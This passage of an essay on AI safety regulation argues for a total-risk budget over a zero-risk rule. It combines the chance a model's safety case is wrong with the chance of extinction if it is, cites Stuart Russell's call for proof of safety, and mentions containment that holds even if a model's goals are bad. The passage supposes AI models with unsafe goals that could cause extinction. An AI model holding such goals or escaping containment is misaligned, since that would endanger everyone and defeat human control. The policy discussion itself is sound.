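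Weaker models could pass much sooner. If a model is so weak that extinction would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening even if its safety argument were wrong, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong adds an extinction risk of 1 in 10 million. A strict budget would allow this model, although a literal rule of zero would still forbid it.

No AI company can yet meet a limit on total risk at the frontier, so for now the limit would have the effect of a ban, and companies could object to it on those grounds. But aircraft makers and drug companies also have to prove that their products are safe before selling them, and Russell wants a similar requirement for AI. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he objects to merely slowing down, which he compares to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He would let developers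 proceed once they had demonstrated the necessary safety properties.

A budget gives developers a way to work towards that point. They could look for independent evidence that a model's goals are safe, which would reduce the chance that the whole safety case is wrong. They could also build containment that would hold even if the model's goals were bad, which would reduce the chance of extinction if the safety case is wrong. Halving either chance would halve the floor on the risk. Under a rule of zero, a developer who had reduced the risk from one in ten to one in a billion would still be refused.
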